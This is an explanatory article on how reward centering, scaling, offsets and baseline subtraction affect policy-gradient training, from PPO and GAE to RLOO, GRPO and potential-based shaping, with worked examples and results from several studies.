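# How reward centering, scaling and baseline choices change what a policy learns

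## How a reward becomes a change in the policy

Reward centering, reward scaling and baseline subtraction adjust the numbers a reinforcement learning system learns from. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, the reward, and an update then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed the method on games and simulated robots, and since 2019 they have also used it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

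Centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward. Scaling multiplies every reward by one positive factor, the reward scale. A reward offset is a constant added to every reward, either at each step or once per episode. A baseline is the expected outcome, which the training program subtracts from the actual outcome later in the calculation. Some recent work on language models disputes the view, common in textbooks, that these adjustments are minor details. Much of their effect depends on where in the training calculation they are made.

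### Policies, episodes and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard set-up. An agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment responds. The policy is the rule for picking actions. Here it is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and πθ(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s.

An episode is one complete run of the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the classic example of a cart that has to balance a pole. The policy pushes the cart left or right and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. The episode ends when the pole tilts past 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. This is called termination, because the rules of the task end the episode. If the programmer also stops every run after 500 steps, a run that reaches the limit ends by truncation. The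 pole was still standing, and more reward would have followed.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some time t onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, so their sum can grow without limit unless episodes end. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state onward under the current policy.

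### The policy-gradient update

Training should raise the expected return, J(θ), but the reward does not depend directly on the policy's weights, θ. Changing the weights changes which actions the policy takes, and therefore which rewards it receives.

A short piece of calculus gets round this. The expected return is a sum over all possible episodes, each one's probability times its return. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the whole sum is again an average over episodes, and sampling can estimate an average. The log probability of an episode then splits into separate terms for the starting state, for the environment's responses and for the actions. Only the action terms contain θ. The rest drop out, and nobody needs to know how the environment works. What remains is the policy gradient:

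$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

For each action in the sampled episodes, the update takes the direction in weight space that would make that action more likely and multiplies it by a weight Ψ. It then sums and averages the results. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and the size of Ψ sets how strongly.

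*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several choices for Ψ, including the total reward of the episode, the reward that follows the action, and the reward that follows the action minus a baseline. This last quantity is the advantage. If the baseline is the true value of the state, the advantage measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

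A baseline that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. Suppose every possible return lies between 10 and 11. With no baseline, each update strongly raises the probability of the sampled action, even if it is a bad one. Good actions get only slightly larger increases, so the policy needs very many samples to reliably favor them. With a baseline of 10.5, an update lowers the probability of a bad action as soon as it is sampled.

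### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. The environment only appends the chosen token to the state. A special end token terminates the episode. Engineers usually also cap the length, and a response that reaches the cap is truncated.

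Each finished response normally receives a single reward. This may be a verifiable reward, computed by a program that gives, for example, 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. It may also come from a reward model, a second network trained on human or AI preferences between pairs of responses. The usual training loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between the scores it gives the two responses in a pair. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the preference data do not fix a zero point, which is one reason engineers feel free to move it.

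Most recipes add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a fixed reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write out the resulting reward for each token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{p_t}{q_t} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{before it}\end{cases}$$

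Here x is the prompt, y is the response, R(x, y) is its score, and β is the penalty coefficient. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the current policy produces token t with probability p_t, and the reference policy produces it with probability q_t. There is usually no discounting (γ = 1), because the score applies to the whole response and there is no good reason to give its early tokens less credit.

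*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats the entire response as a single action. It argues that when the only score comes at the end, there is no benefit to modeling each partial response as a separate decision point. All tokens in the response then share one advantage, whereas treating each token as an action allows each to have its own.

### Four places where a number can enter

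Between the score of a response and the change in the weights, a constant, a factor or an average can enter at four places.

1. The reward. Engineers may add an offset, apply a scale, subtract a running average, or standardize the rewards over a batch (subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which code often calls whitening). Hard-coded rewards enter here too. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that reach their end token and giving the others a penalty. If that penalty is a fixed number, it stays where it is when the other rewards move.
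2. The value estimate. Some methods train a second network to predict the return and use its prediction as the baseline. The prediction has to follow any offset or rescaling of the rewards, and the discount factor affects its size as well.
3. The advantage. Many programs standardize once more at this point, over the whole batch or over a group of responses to one prompt.
4. The average over tokens. Responses differ in length, and the program has to merge thousands of token-level terms into one loss, the number that the optimizer minimizes. It can divide each response's sum by that response's own length, divide the total by the number of tokens in the batch, or divide by a fixed constant.

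Standard methods differ in which of these places they use.

### PPO and generalized advantage estimation

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It usually trains a value network V alongside the policy. The basic ingredient of its advantage is the one-step surprise,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

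which is the reward just received plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. Generalized advantage estimation, from the 2015 paper, adds up the surprises that follow an action, with weights that shrink over time:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the value network. At λ = 0 only the first surprise counts, so the estimate has little noise, but errors in V bias the update. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and leave the actual return minus V(s_t), which is noisier, but errors in V no longer bias the update.

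As Shen and colleagues explain, the program sets the value after termination to zero because no more reward can follow. After truncation, it uses the value network's prediction for the rest of the unfinished episode.

PPO then limits the size of each update. Let ρ_t be the probability of the token under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximizes the average of

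$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

with ε often at 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, there is no further gain in raising it, and the same holds in reverse for a negative advantage. On seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 marks a random policy and 1 the best result, the 2017 paper reports an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

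Much of this machinery seems less necessary for language models, which start from a trained network rather than random weights. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. When they tried several values of λ on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased, so relying more on the value network reduced the reward.

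### RLOO and GRPO

A value network for a language model is typically about as large as the model itself, and it has to learn a value for every token from a single score at the end of the response. Two popular methods remove the value network. They sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each response's score with the others'.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each response with the mean reward of the others. REINFORCE is the original policy-gradient algorithm of 1992. With G responses and rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of response i is

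$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Ahmadian and colleagues brought the leave-one-out baseline to language models and credit the formula to a 2019 paper by Kool and co-authors. The gradient estimate remains unbiased because each response's baseline excludes that response's own reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) identifies lower memory use as the practical advantage, since there is no value network to store.

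Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

Here R̄ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Every token in response i gets this advantage. Let C_i(t) be PPO's clipped term for token t of response i, with this advantage in it. GRPO maximizes the average over prompts of

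$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{C_i(1) + C_i(2) + \dots + C_i(|y_i|)}{|y_i|} \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where |y_i| is the length of response i in tokens. The KL penalty has moved: PPO and RLOO subtract it from the reward, so it passes through the advantage calculation, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term in the loss. In the original experiment the DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question with β = 0.04, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

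*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or the response length. Lambert shows that multiplying Dr. GRPO's advantage by the constant G/(G − 1) gives the RLOO advantage.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the centered rewards are 0.75 and three times −0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, which is 0.433. The GRPO advantages are therefore 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 for the correct response and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. (Some code divides by G − 1 inside the square root. The standard deviation is then 0.5, and the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5.)

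The table shows the effect on the advantages of adding 10 to every response's reward or doubling every reward. It lists the advantage of the correct response first, then that of each wrong one.

| Rewards | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 and −0.33 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 11, 10, 10, 10 | 1.00 and −0.33 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 and −0.67 | 1.50 and −0.50 | 1.73 and −0.58 |

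The offset doesn't change the advantages in any of the three columns, because each method subtracts an average that shifts by the same amount. Doubling the rewards doubles the advantages in RLOO and Dr. GRPO but leaves them unchanged in GRPO, which divides by a standard deviation that also doubles. An offset of 10 at every token would change the advantages when responses differ in length, because a longer response would receive a larger total offset.

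PPO takes time to cancel the same offset, unless the program also standardizes advantages over the batch. Suppose it doesn't, λ = 1, there is no KL penalty, and the value network has learned to predict 0.25 for this prompt. When the rewards jump by 10, the first advantages are 10.75 for the correct response and 9.75 for the wrong ones, so the update pushes up the probability of all four. The advantages return to 0.75 and −0.25 only once the network has learned to predict 10.25.

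If all four responses had been wrong, or all four right, every centered reward would be zero and so would every advantage. Such a group contributes nothing to the policy-gradient part of the update, and shifting or scaling all its rewards equally doesn't change that.

There are three views of what these adjustments do to a trained policy. The first is that they are harmless, because multiplying rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to every return does not change which policy is best, and a proper baseline drops out of the expected gradient. The second is that they leave the best policy unchanged but affect the speed, noise and stability of training. Lambert, for example, describes whitening as an aid to stability. The third is that some of them change the objective itself, so that training produces a different policy even when it runs perfectly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like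 Training* argues this about GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives some questions more weight than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes the same argument.

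## The case that these choices are harmless

The case that these choices are harmless rests on a few proofs, most of them short. Some show that an adjustment preserves the best policies, and others show that it preserves the whole ranking of policies by expected return. The ranking matters more in practice because training rarely reaches the best possible policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest preserving it for this reason. Suppose three answers to a question earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and an adjustment changes these rewards to 1, 0 and 0.5. The best policy is unchanged, but a policy that never finds the best answer will now learn to prefer the answer that was originally worst.

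A proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that adding a term F, such as an offset, to the reward preserves the best policies for every original reward R exactly when F alone gives every policy the same expected return. If R is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, so they must remain equally good when F is the only reward. F alone must therefore give them all the same expected return, C. Adding such an F to any other R raises every policy's expected return by C, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

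### Baselines that do not depend on the action

A baseline enters the gradient rather than the reward, so it needs its own proof. In state s, a baseline b(s) contributes the following to the expected gradient, apart from a minus sign:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the same log-probability identity as the policy gradient. The second holds because the action probabilities sum to 1 for any weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

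Suppose a policy has a single weight, the log-odds of choosing action A over action B, and chooses A 80% of the time. The gradient of the log probability is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A baseline of 1,000 multiplies both gradients by 1,000, so the average is still zero.

So a baseline can be very inaccurate without biasing the update. It can depend on the prompt, the text so far, or the rewards of other responses that the model sampled independently, but not on the action being evaluated. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to each action's own reward makes every advantage zero, and the policy learns nothing.

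Bay and Yearick (2026) apply the same identity to language models in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treating the whole response as the action. For right-or-wrong rewards, the expected update with any such baseline is the gradient of the model's probability of answering correctly. They regard subtracting a baseline as largely uncontroversial for this reason.

The proof assumes an exact expectation as well as a baseline that is independent of the action, but real training averages over a finite sample. If the policy above happens to choose A nine times out of ten instead of eight, the ten gradients add up to 9 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 1, and the baseline of 1,000 turns this into a push of 1,000 in the wrong direction. Such pushes cancel over many batches, but within a single batch they can outweigh the rest of the update.

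### Constant offsets and positive factors

Suppose every episode lasts exactly T steps. Multiply each reward by a positive number c and add k at every step. The return G becomes

$$G' = c\,G + k\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1})$$

The bracketed term is the same for every episode, so each policy's expected return is multiplied by c and shifted by a fixed amount. The ranking of policies does not change, and neither does the direction of the gradient. The gradient becomes c times as long, which an engineer can undo by dividing the learning rate by c.

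For a task that never ends, with γ below 1, the bracket equals 1/(1 − γ). Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, illustrate this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, where the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give 0. At γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The average reward is 1 per step, and subtracting it from every reward lowers every value by 100, to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The differences between the states' values don't change, and only those differences matter for choosing an action.

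*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes a policy's expected return as a sum over all possible steps, with each step's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes it. The policy affects only these counts. Adding k to the reward on every step therefore adds k times the total count to the return. The total count is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy in a task that never ends, and it is also the same for every policy in a task of fixed length, so the offset doesn't change how policies rank. If a policy can change how long an episode lasts, it can change the total count, and a per-step offset can then change the ranking.

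A constant reward offset added once per episode, as is usual for language models, can be harmless even when episodes differ in length. Without discounting, it adds the same amount to the return of a short answer and a long one.

But the offset must apply to every outcome. Suppose finished answers score around 3, and the program gives −1 to any answer without an end token. If an engineer subtracts 5 from the reward model's scores but leaves the hard-coded −1 alone, finished answers earn around −2 and unfinished ones still earn −1, so unfinished answers now score higher.

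The numbers c and k also have to stay the same across policies. Suppose two policies earn an average of 1 and 3 per step. If a program subtracts each policy's own average from its rewards, both policies average zero and can no longer be ranked. Reward centering avoids this by treating the average as a fixed number during each update. The centered rewards are fine for comparing actions under one policy, but their total cannot be used to compare two policies.

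Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in tasks with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The first is multiplication by a positive constant. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to two equally likely outcomes with rewards of 0 and 10, both rewards can be changed to 5. The third is potential-based shaping, and they count constant offsets as a special case of it.

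### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress, because a reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from. This can go wrong. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus in 1999 that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to every step from s to s′ the reward

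$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. The proof is to add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through states s₀ to s_N. Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so the shaped return is

$$G' = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy does not choose the starting state, so the last term is the same for all policies. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the middle term shrinks to zero, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount. The discount factor in the bonus has to match the one in the return, or the potentials of the intermediate states do not cancel.

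When episodes end, the middle term remains and depends on the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two final states. Entering the worse one gives a reward of 0, and entering the better one gives 100. If the worse state has a potential of 1,000, the better one 10, and the state before them 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The worse state then has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

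The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the bonus on the final step instead, but this does not work, because the potentials of the states just before the end can cause the same trouble. The state can keep its usual potential in any episode that passes through it and continues. Skalse and colleagues include the condition in their definition of shaping, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) also adopts it for tasks of finite length. That paper uses the invariance to search among equivalent versions of a reward function for one that people can read more easily.

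Adding a constant k to the reward at each step is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state, Φ = −k/(1 − γ), since γΦ − Φ is then k. In a task that never ends, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a task with final states, that guarantee requires the potential to be zero at those states, and this constant potential isn't. The total offset then depends on when the episode stops, so it can change which policy is optimal.

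Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a more intuitive reason to think these choices are harmless. Some methods learn a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that follows it. Wiewiora proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential Φ. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward therefore has the same effect as starting every Q-value 100 lower. The learner still has to correct its initial estimates, but they don't change which actions are good.

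### The free constant in reward models

Rewards learned from preferences come with an offset that nobody chose. The usual model of a rater says that the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂, for prompt x, is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so preference data do not determine the zero point, which can even differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and subtracting 40 from the score of every answer to a legal question would not change any comparison between two answers to the same prompt.

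If two reward models predict the same probability for every pair of answers to a prompt, they agree on every difference between scores, so their scores for that prompt can differ only by a constant c(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities also determine the scale. Doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer from 73% to 88%. Skalse and colleagues point out that the information about scale comes from raters' inconsistency. If raters never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only which answer is better, and the scale would be undetermined too.

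The constant c(x) does not depend on the response, so it behaves like a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. It also cancels under a KL penalty. The zero point was arbitrary, so subtracting c(x) discards no information from the raters. This is probably the best argument for centering a reward model's scores. It is also an argument against attaching meaning to a raw score or comparing it with a fixed penalty, because the preference data do not determine whether −1 is a low score or a high one for a given prompt.

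The argument assumes that raters compare only complete responses to the same prompt, that the formula describes them correctly, and that there is enough data to determine every difference. Other kinds of comparison leave fewer free constants. When raters compare whole episodes with different starting points, Skalse and colleagues find a single free constant for all starting points instead of one for each. If raters can also compare fragments of episodes, including a single step against an empty fragment, no free constant remains, because the empty fragment has a return of exactly zero and so fixes the zero point.

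### Subtracting the group mean

The group mean in GRPO and Dr. GRPO includes the reward of the response being judged, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. RLOO's baseline follows the rule. Even so, centering on the group mean gives the RLOO advantage up to a constant factor, and Bay and Yearick prove this in two lines. Let b_i be RLOO's baseline for response i. The rewards of the whole group add up to R_i + (G − 1)b_i, so

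$$R_i - \text{mean} = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

Including a response's own reward in the baseline mean shrinks every response's advantage by the same fraction. With four responses, the mean-centered advantage is 75% of the RLOO advantage, and with 64 it is 98%. The expected gradient therefore keeps its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for its smaller size.

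The scaling factor relative to RLOO is (n − 1)/n for a group of n responses, so it is the same for every prompt only if all groups are the same size. Suppose a program discards some responses, leaving 4 for one prompt and 16 for another. The factors are then 0.75 and 0.94, so the second prompt gets 25% more weight relative to the first than it would under RLOO, a small distortion that is easy to correct.

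On Bay and Yearick's account, dividing by the standard deviation is therefore the only step in GRPO's advantage that changes the objective. Their analysis leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Leaving out clipping makes no difference at the first update after sampling, because the policy is still the one that produced the responses and every probability ratio is still 1. It can matter in later updates on the same batch, when the ratios have moved away from 1.

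### What the proofs assume

None of these results is in dispute. Whether they apply to a given training run depends on six premises, though not every proof needs all of them:

1. Episodes have equal lengths, or the task never ends. Offsets paid at every step need this, while an offset paid once per episode, without discounting, does not.
2. There are no hard-coded rewards. A shift in the other rewards changes where a fixed penalty for a missing end token, or a fixed reward for a refusal, ranks among them.
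3. The baseline does not depend on the action. The group mean is a tolerable exception as long as all groups have the same size.
4. Expectations are exact. With finite samples, an offset or a poor baseline adds noise, and a value network needs time to catch up with a shift.
5. Nothing is clipped. If a program caps rewards at 1, then adding 0.5 to rewards of 0.5 and 0.9 makes them equal. PPO's limit on probability ratios works differently for positive and negative advantages, so an offset that flips an advantage's sign also changes which limit applies.
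6. The program does not adjust rewards with statistics that depend on the policy. A fixed reward scale of 2 is harmless, but a group's standard deviation differs between prompts and changes as the policy learns, so dividing by it is not multiplication by one constant.

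## The case that they affect only how well training runs

The proofs in the previous section establish which policy is best, but not how long training takes to find it or whether training finds it at all. On the second view, offsets, scales and baselines leave the best policy unchanged and affect only how well training finds it. A poor choice makes learning slow, noisy or unstable.

If these choices affect only how well training runs, the difference between a good choice and a poor one should disappear with enough training. The evidence mostly supports this for offsets and scales in value learning. It is less clear for baselines, because a policy trained with a poor baseline can settle on a worse action and stop trying the better one.

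### The constant inside every value

Take a task that never ends and a policy that earns an average reward of r̄ per step. Each reward R is the average plus a deviation from it, so the discounted value of a state splits into two parts:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_{t+1}\right] = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (R_{t+1}-\bar r)\right]$$

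The term r̄/(1 − γ) is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which action to choose. The remaining sum depends on the state and measures how much better or worse than usual things will go from there. As γ approaches 1, the r̄/(1 − γ) term grows without limit, while the state-dependent part approaches a finite value, provided the policy ends up visiting the same mix of states wherever it starts. Naik and colleagues trace this split to David Blackwell's 1962 work.

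Adding 1 to every reward raises r̄ by 1, and so raises every value by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Raising the discount factor has a similar effect even when nothing is added to the rewards. In the three-state loop from the previous section, the values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92 at γ = 0.8 and close to 100 at γ = 0.99. The centered values change little, from 1.15, −1.07 and −0.08 to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

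A value network has to learn the constant from data, along with everything else. A 1% error on a value of 100 is an error of 1, about as large as the difference between states A and C in the loop, so the policy learns from comparisons that are mostly error.

Reward centering stores the constant as a single number instead. The program keeps an estimate R̄ of the average reward, moves it a little toward each new reward, and trains the value network on R − R̄. The estimate does not have to be right. If it is off by k, every value keeps a leftover constant of k/(1 − γ), which is inconvenient but doesn't change how states compare. Ordinary value learning is the same as centering with R̄ fixed at zero, and it still converges to the true values when the program stores a separate value for each state. Naik and colleagues conclude that the issue is mainly the speed of learning.

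A running average goes wrong when the data come from a different policy than the one under evaluation. One of their tests has seven states in a row, with a reward of 7 for stepping off the right end and 1 for stepping off the left. The policy under evaluation goes left or right with equal probability and earns 0.25 per step. When the data came from a policy that went right 70% of the time, the running average settled near 0.5. At γ = 0.99, that error of 0.25 shifts every value by 25. The remedy is to update R̄ with the same one-step surprise that trains the values:

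$$\delta = R - \bar R + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

Here α is the step size for the values, and η sets how fast the average moves relative to them. When the data come from another policy, each surprise also gets a weight that corrects for the difference in action probabilities. This estimate came much closer to 0.25.

The main experiment was a queuing task. Jobs arrive with a priority of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the program accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. Accepting a job earns a reward proportional to its priority. The program used Q-learning, a standard method for learning Q-values, and each setting had 50 runs. The table gives the typical size of the learned values late in training.

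| Discount factor γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 267.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.5 | 0.5 |

Performance got worse as γ approached 1, but only without centering. The researchers then added a constant (−8, −4, 0, 4 or 8) to every reward and subtracted it before comparing scores. The uncentered learner behaved quite differently across the five versions of the task, while the centered learner behaved about the same.

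In Catch, a game of catching falling fruit, the uncentered learner did well even at large discount factors, but not after the researchers shifted the rewards by 2. It may have done well on the original rewards only because they averaged close to zero.

In preliminary tests with PPO on six simulated robots, with ten runs each, centering gave slight improvements on all six. A small gain is roughly what one would expect. Centering shifts every value by the same constant, which cancels when one value is subtracted from another to compute an advantage. The exact policy update therefore doesn't change, and centering can help only by making the values easier for the network to learn. All of this applies only to tasks that never end, for the reasons given in the previous section.

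### Adding 100 to every reward

These tasks were small. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested larger ones: 15 robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and six Atari games. Five of the robot tasks had no resets, five reset the robot after a fall or flip with a penalty of 10, and five let the policy decide when to reset. A reset counts as an ordinary step and rewards continue after it, so adding a constant to every reward can't change how policies rank.

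They trained PPO and three algorithms that learn from stored experience (DDPG, TD3 and SAC) on the robots. Then they added 100 to every reward, trained again, and subtracted the 100 before comparing. Each setting had ten runs of 3 million steps. They measured the percentage change in a policy's margin over random behaviour, so −100% means the policy ended up no better than random, and anything lower means it ended up worse.

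The margin fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. The table shows two of the tasks with resets after a fall or flip, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Humanoid (a walking figure with many joints).

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, uncentered | HalfCheetah, centered | Humanoid, uncentered | Humanoid, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −93% | +2% | −106% | −3% |
| TD3 | −96% | +4% | −132% | −8% |
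| SAC | −55% | 0% | −114% | −3% |
| PPO | −70% | +4% | −46% | −2% |

This is a very large effect for a change that leaves the ranking of policies the same. Centering the rewards removes almost all of it, as the second view predicts. Results varied more in the tasks without resets. On Swimmer, for example, the centered algorithms did between 19% worse and 87% better with the offset, but none of the algorithms had learned that task well in the first place.

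PPO's losses are surprising because this version of PPO standardized its advantages, which removes any constant shared by the whole batch. Standardization probably didn't prevent the losses because it subtracts the same number from every advantage in the batch, while the errors of a half-trained value network differ from state to state. Standardizing advantages is therefore no substitute for centering rewards before the advantages are computed.

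Centering also helped without an added offset. The average gain on the robot tasks was 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC average is misleading because it includes a 2,273% gain on Swimmer; the average over the other 14 tasks is about 7%. On the Atari games, DQN (a Q-learning method that uses a neural network) gained 11% on average.

The study's findings differ from the earlier one's on one point. Naik and colleagues found that centering let them raise the discount factor, γ, toward 1 without harm, while Wan and colleagues found that it removed most of the harm but not all. When they raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on Humanoid with automatic resets, the uncentered algorithms lost 42% to 75% of their margin and the centered ones lost 3% to 13%. On an ant-shaped robot without resets, TD3 lost about 60% without centering and 66% with it. With a larger γ, the program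 must also plan further ahead, and centering doesn't make that easier.

### Scaling a reward and clipping it

The scale of the rewards causes similar trouble, as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains. If all the targets of a value network double, the weights in its last layer have to double and its errors double too. The update to the earlier layers is proportional to the product of the two, so it quadruples. A step size that suits one task can therefore be far too large or small for another.

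DQN, which learned many Atari games with the same settings, avoided the problem by clipping every reward to lie between −1 and 1. In Pong this changes nothing, because no reward lies outside that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns at least 100, but after clipping both earn 1.

Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value targets and trains the network on standardized targets. Whenever μ and σ change, it also rescales the last layer, with weights W and bias b, so that the network's predictions stay the same:

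$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the network predicts a value of 3 for a state while μ = 0 and σ = 1, and then much larger targets arrive and change them to μ = 50 and σ = 10. The rescaled layer outputs (3 − 50)/10 = −4.7. Converting back gives 10 × (−4.7) + 50 = 3, as before. Without this correction, one large reward would change the predictions for every state, including those that were already accurate.

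The researchers found that with raw rewards, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 57 Atari games. Clipping the rewards reduced that range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%.

The two versions learned to play differently, so scores on individual games rose or fell by large amounts that the averages don't show. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards had no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot a mothership worth many points and moved on to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved, and this safer strategy scored higher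 in the long run. Both agents discounted at γ = 0.99, which let them look only about a dozen seconds ahead.

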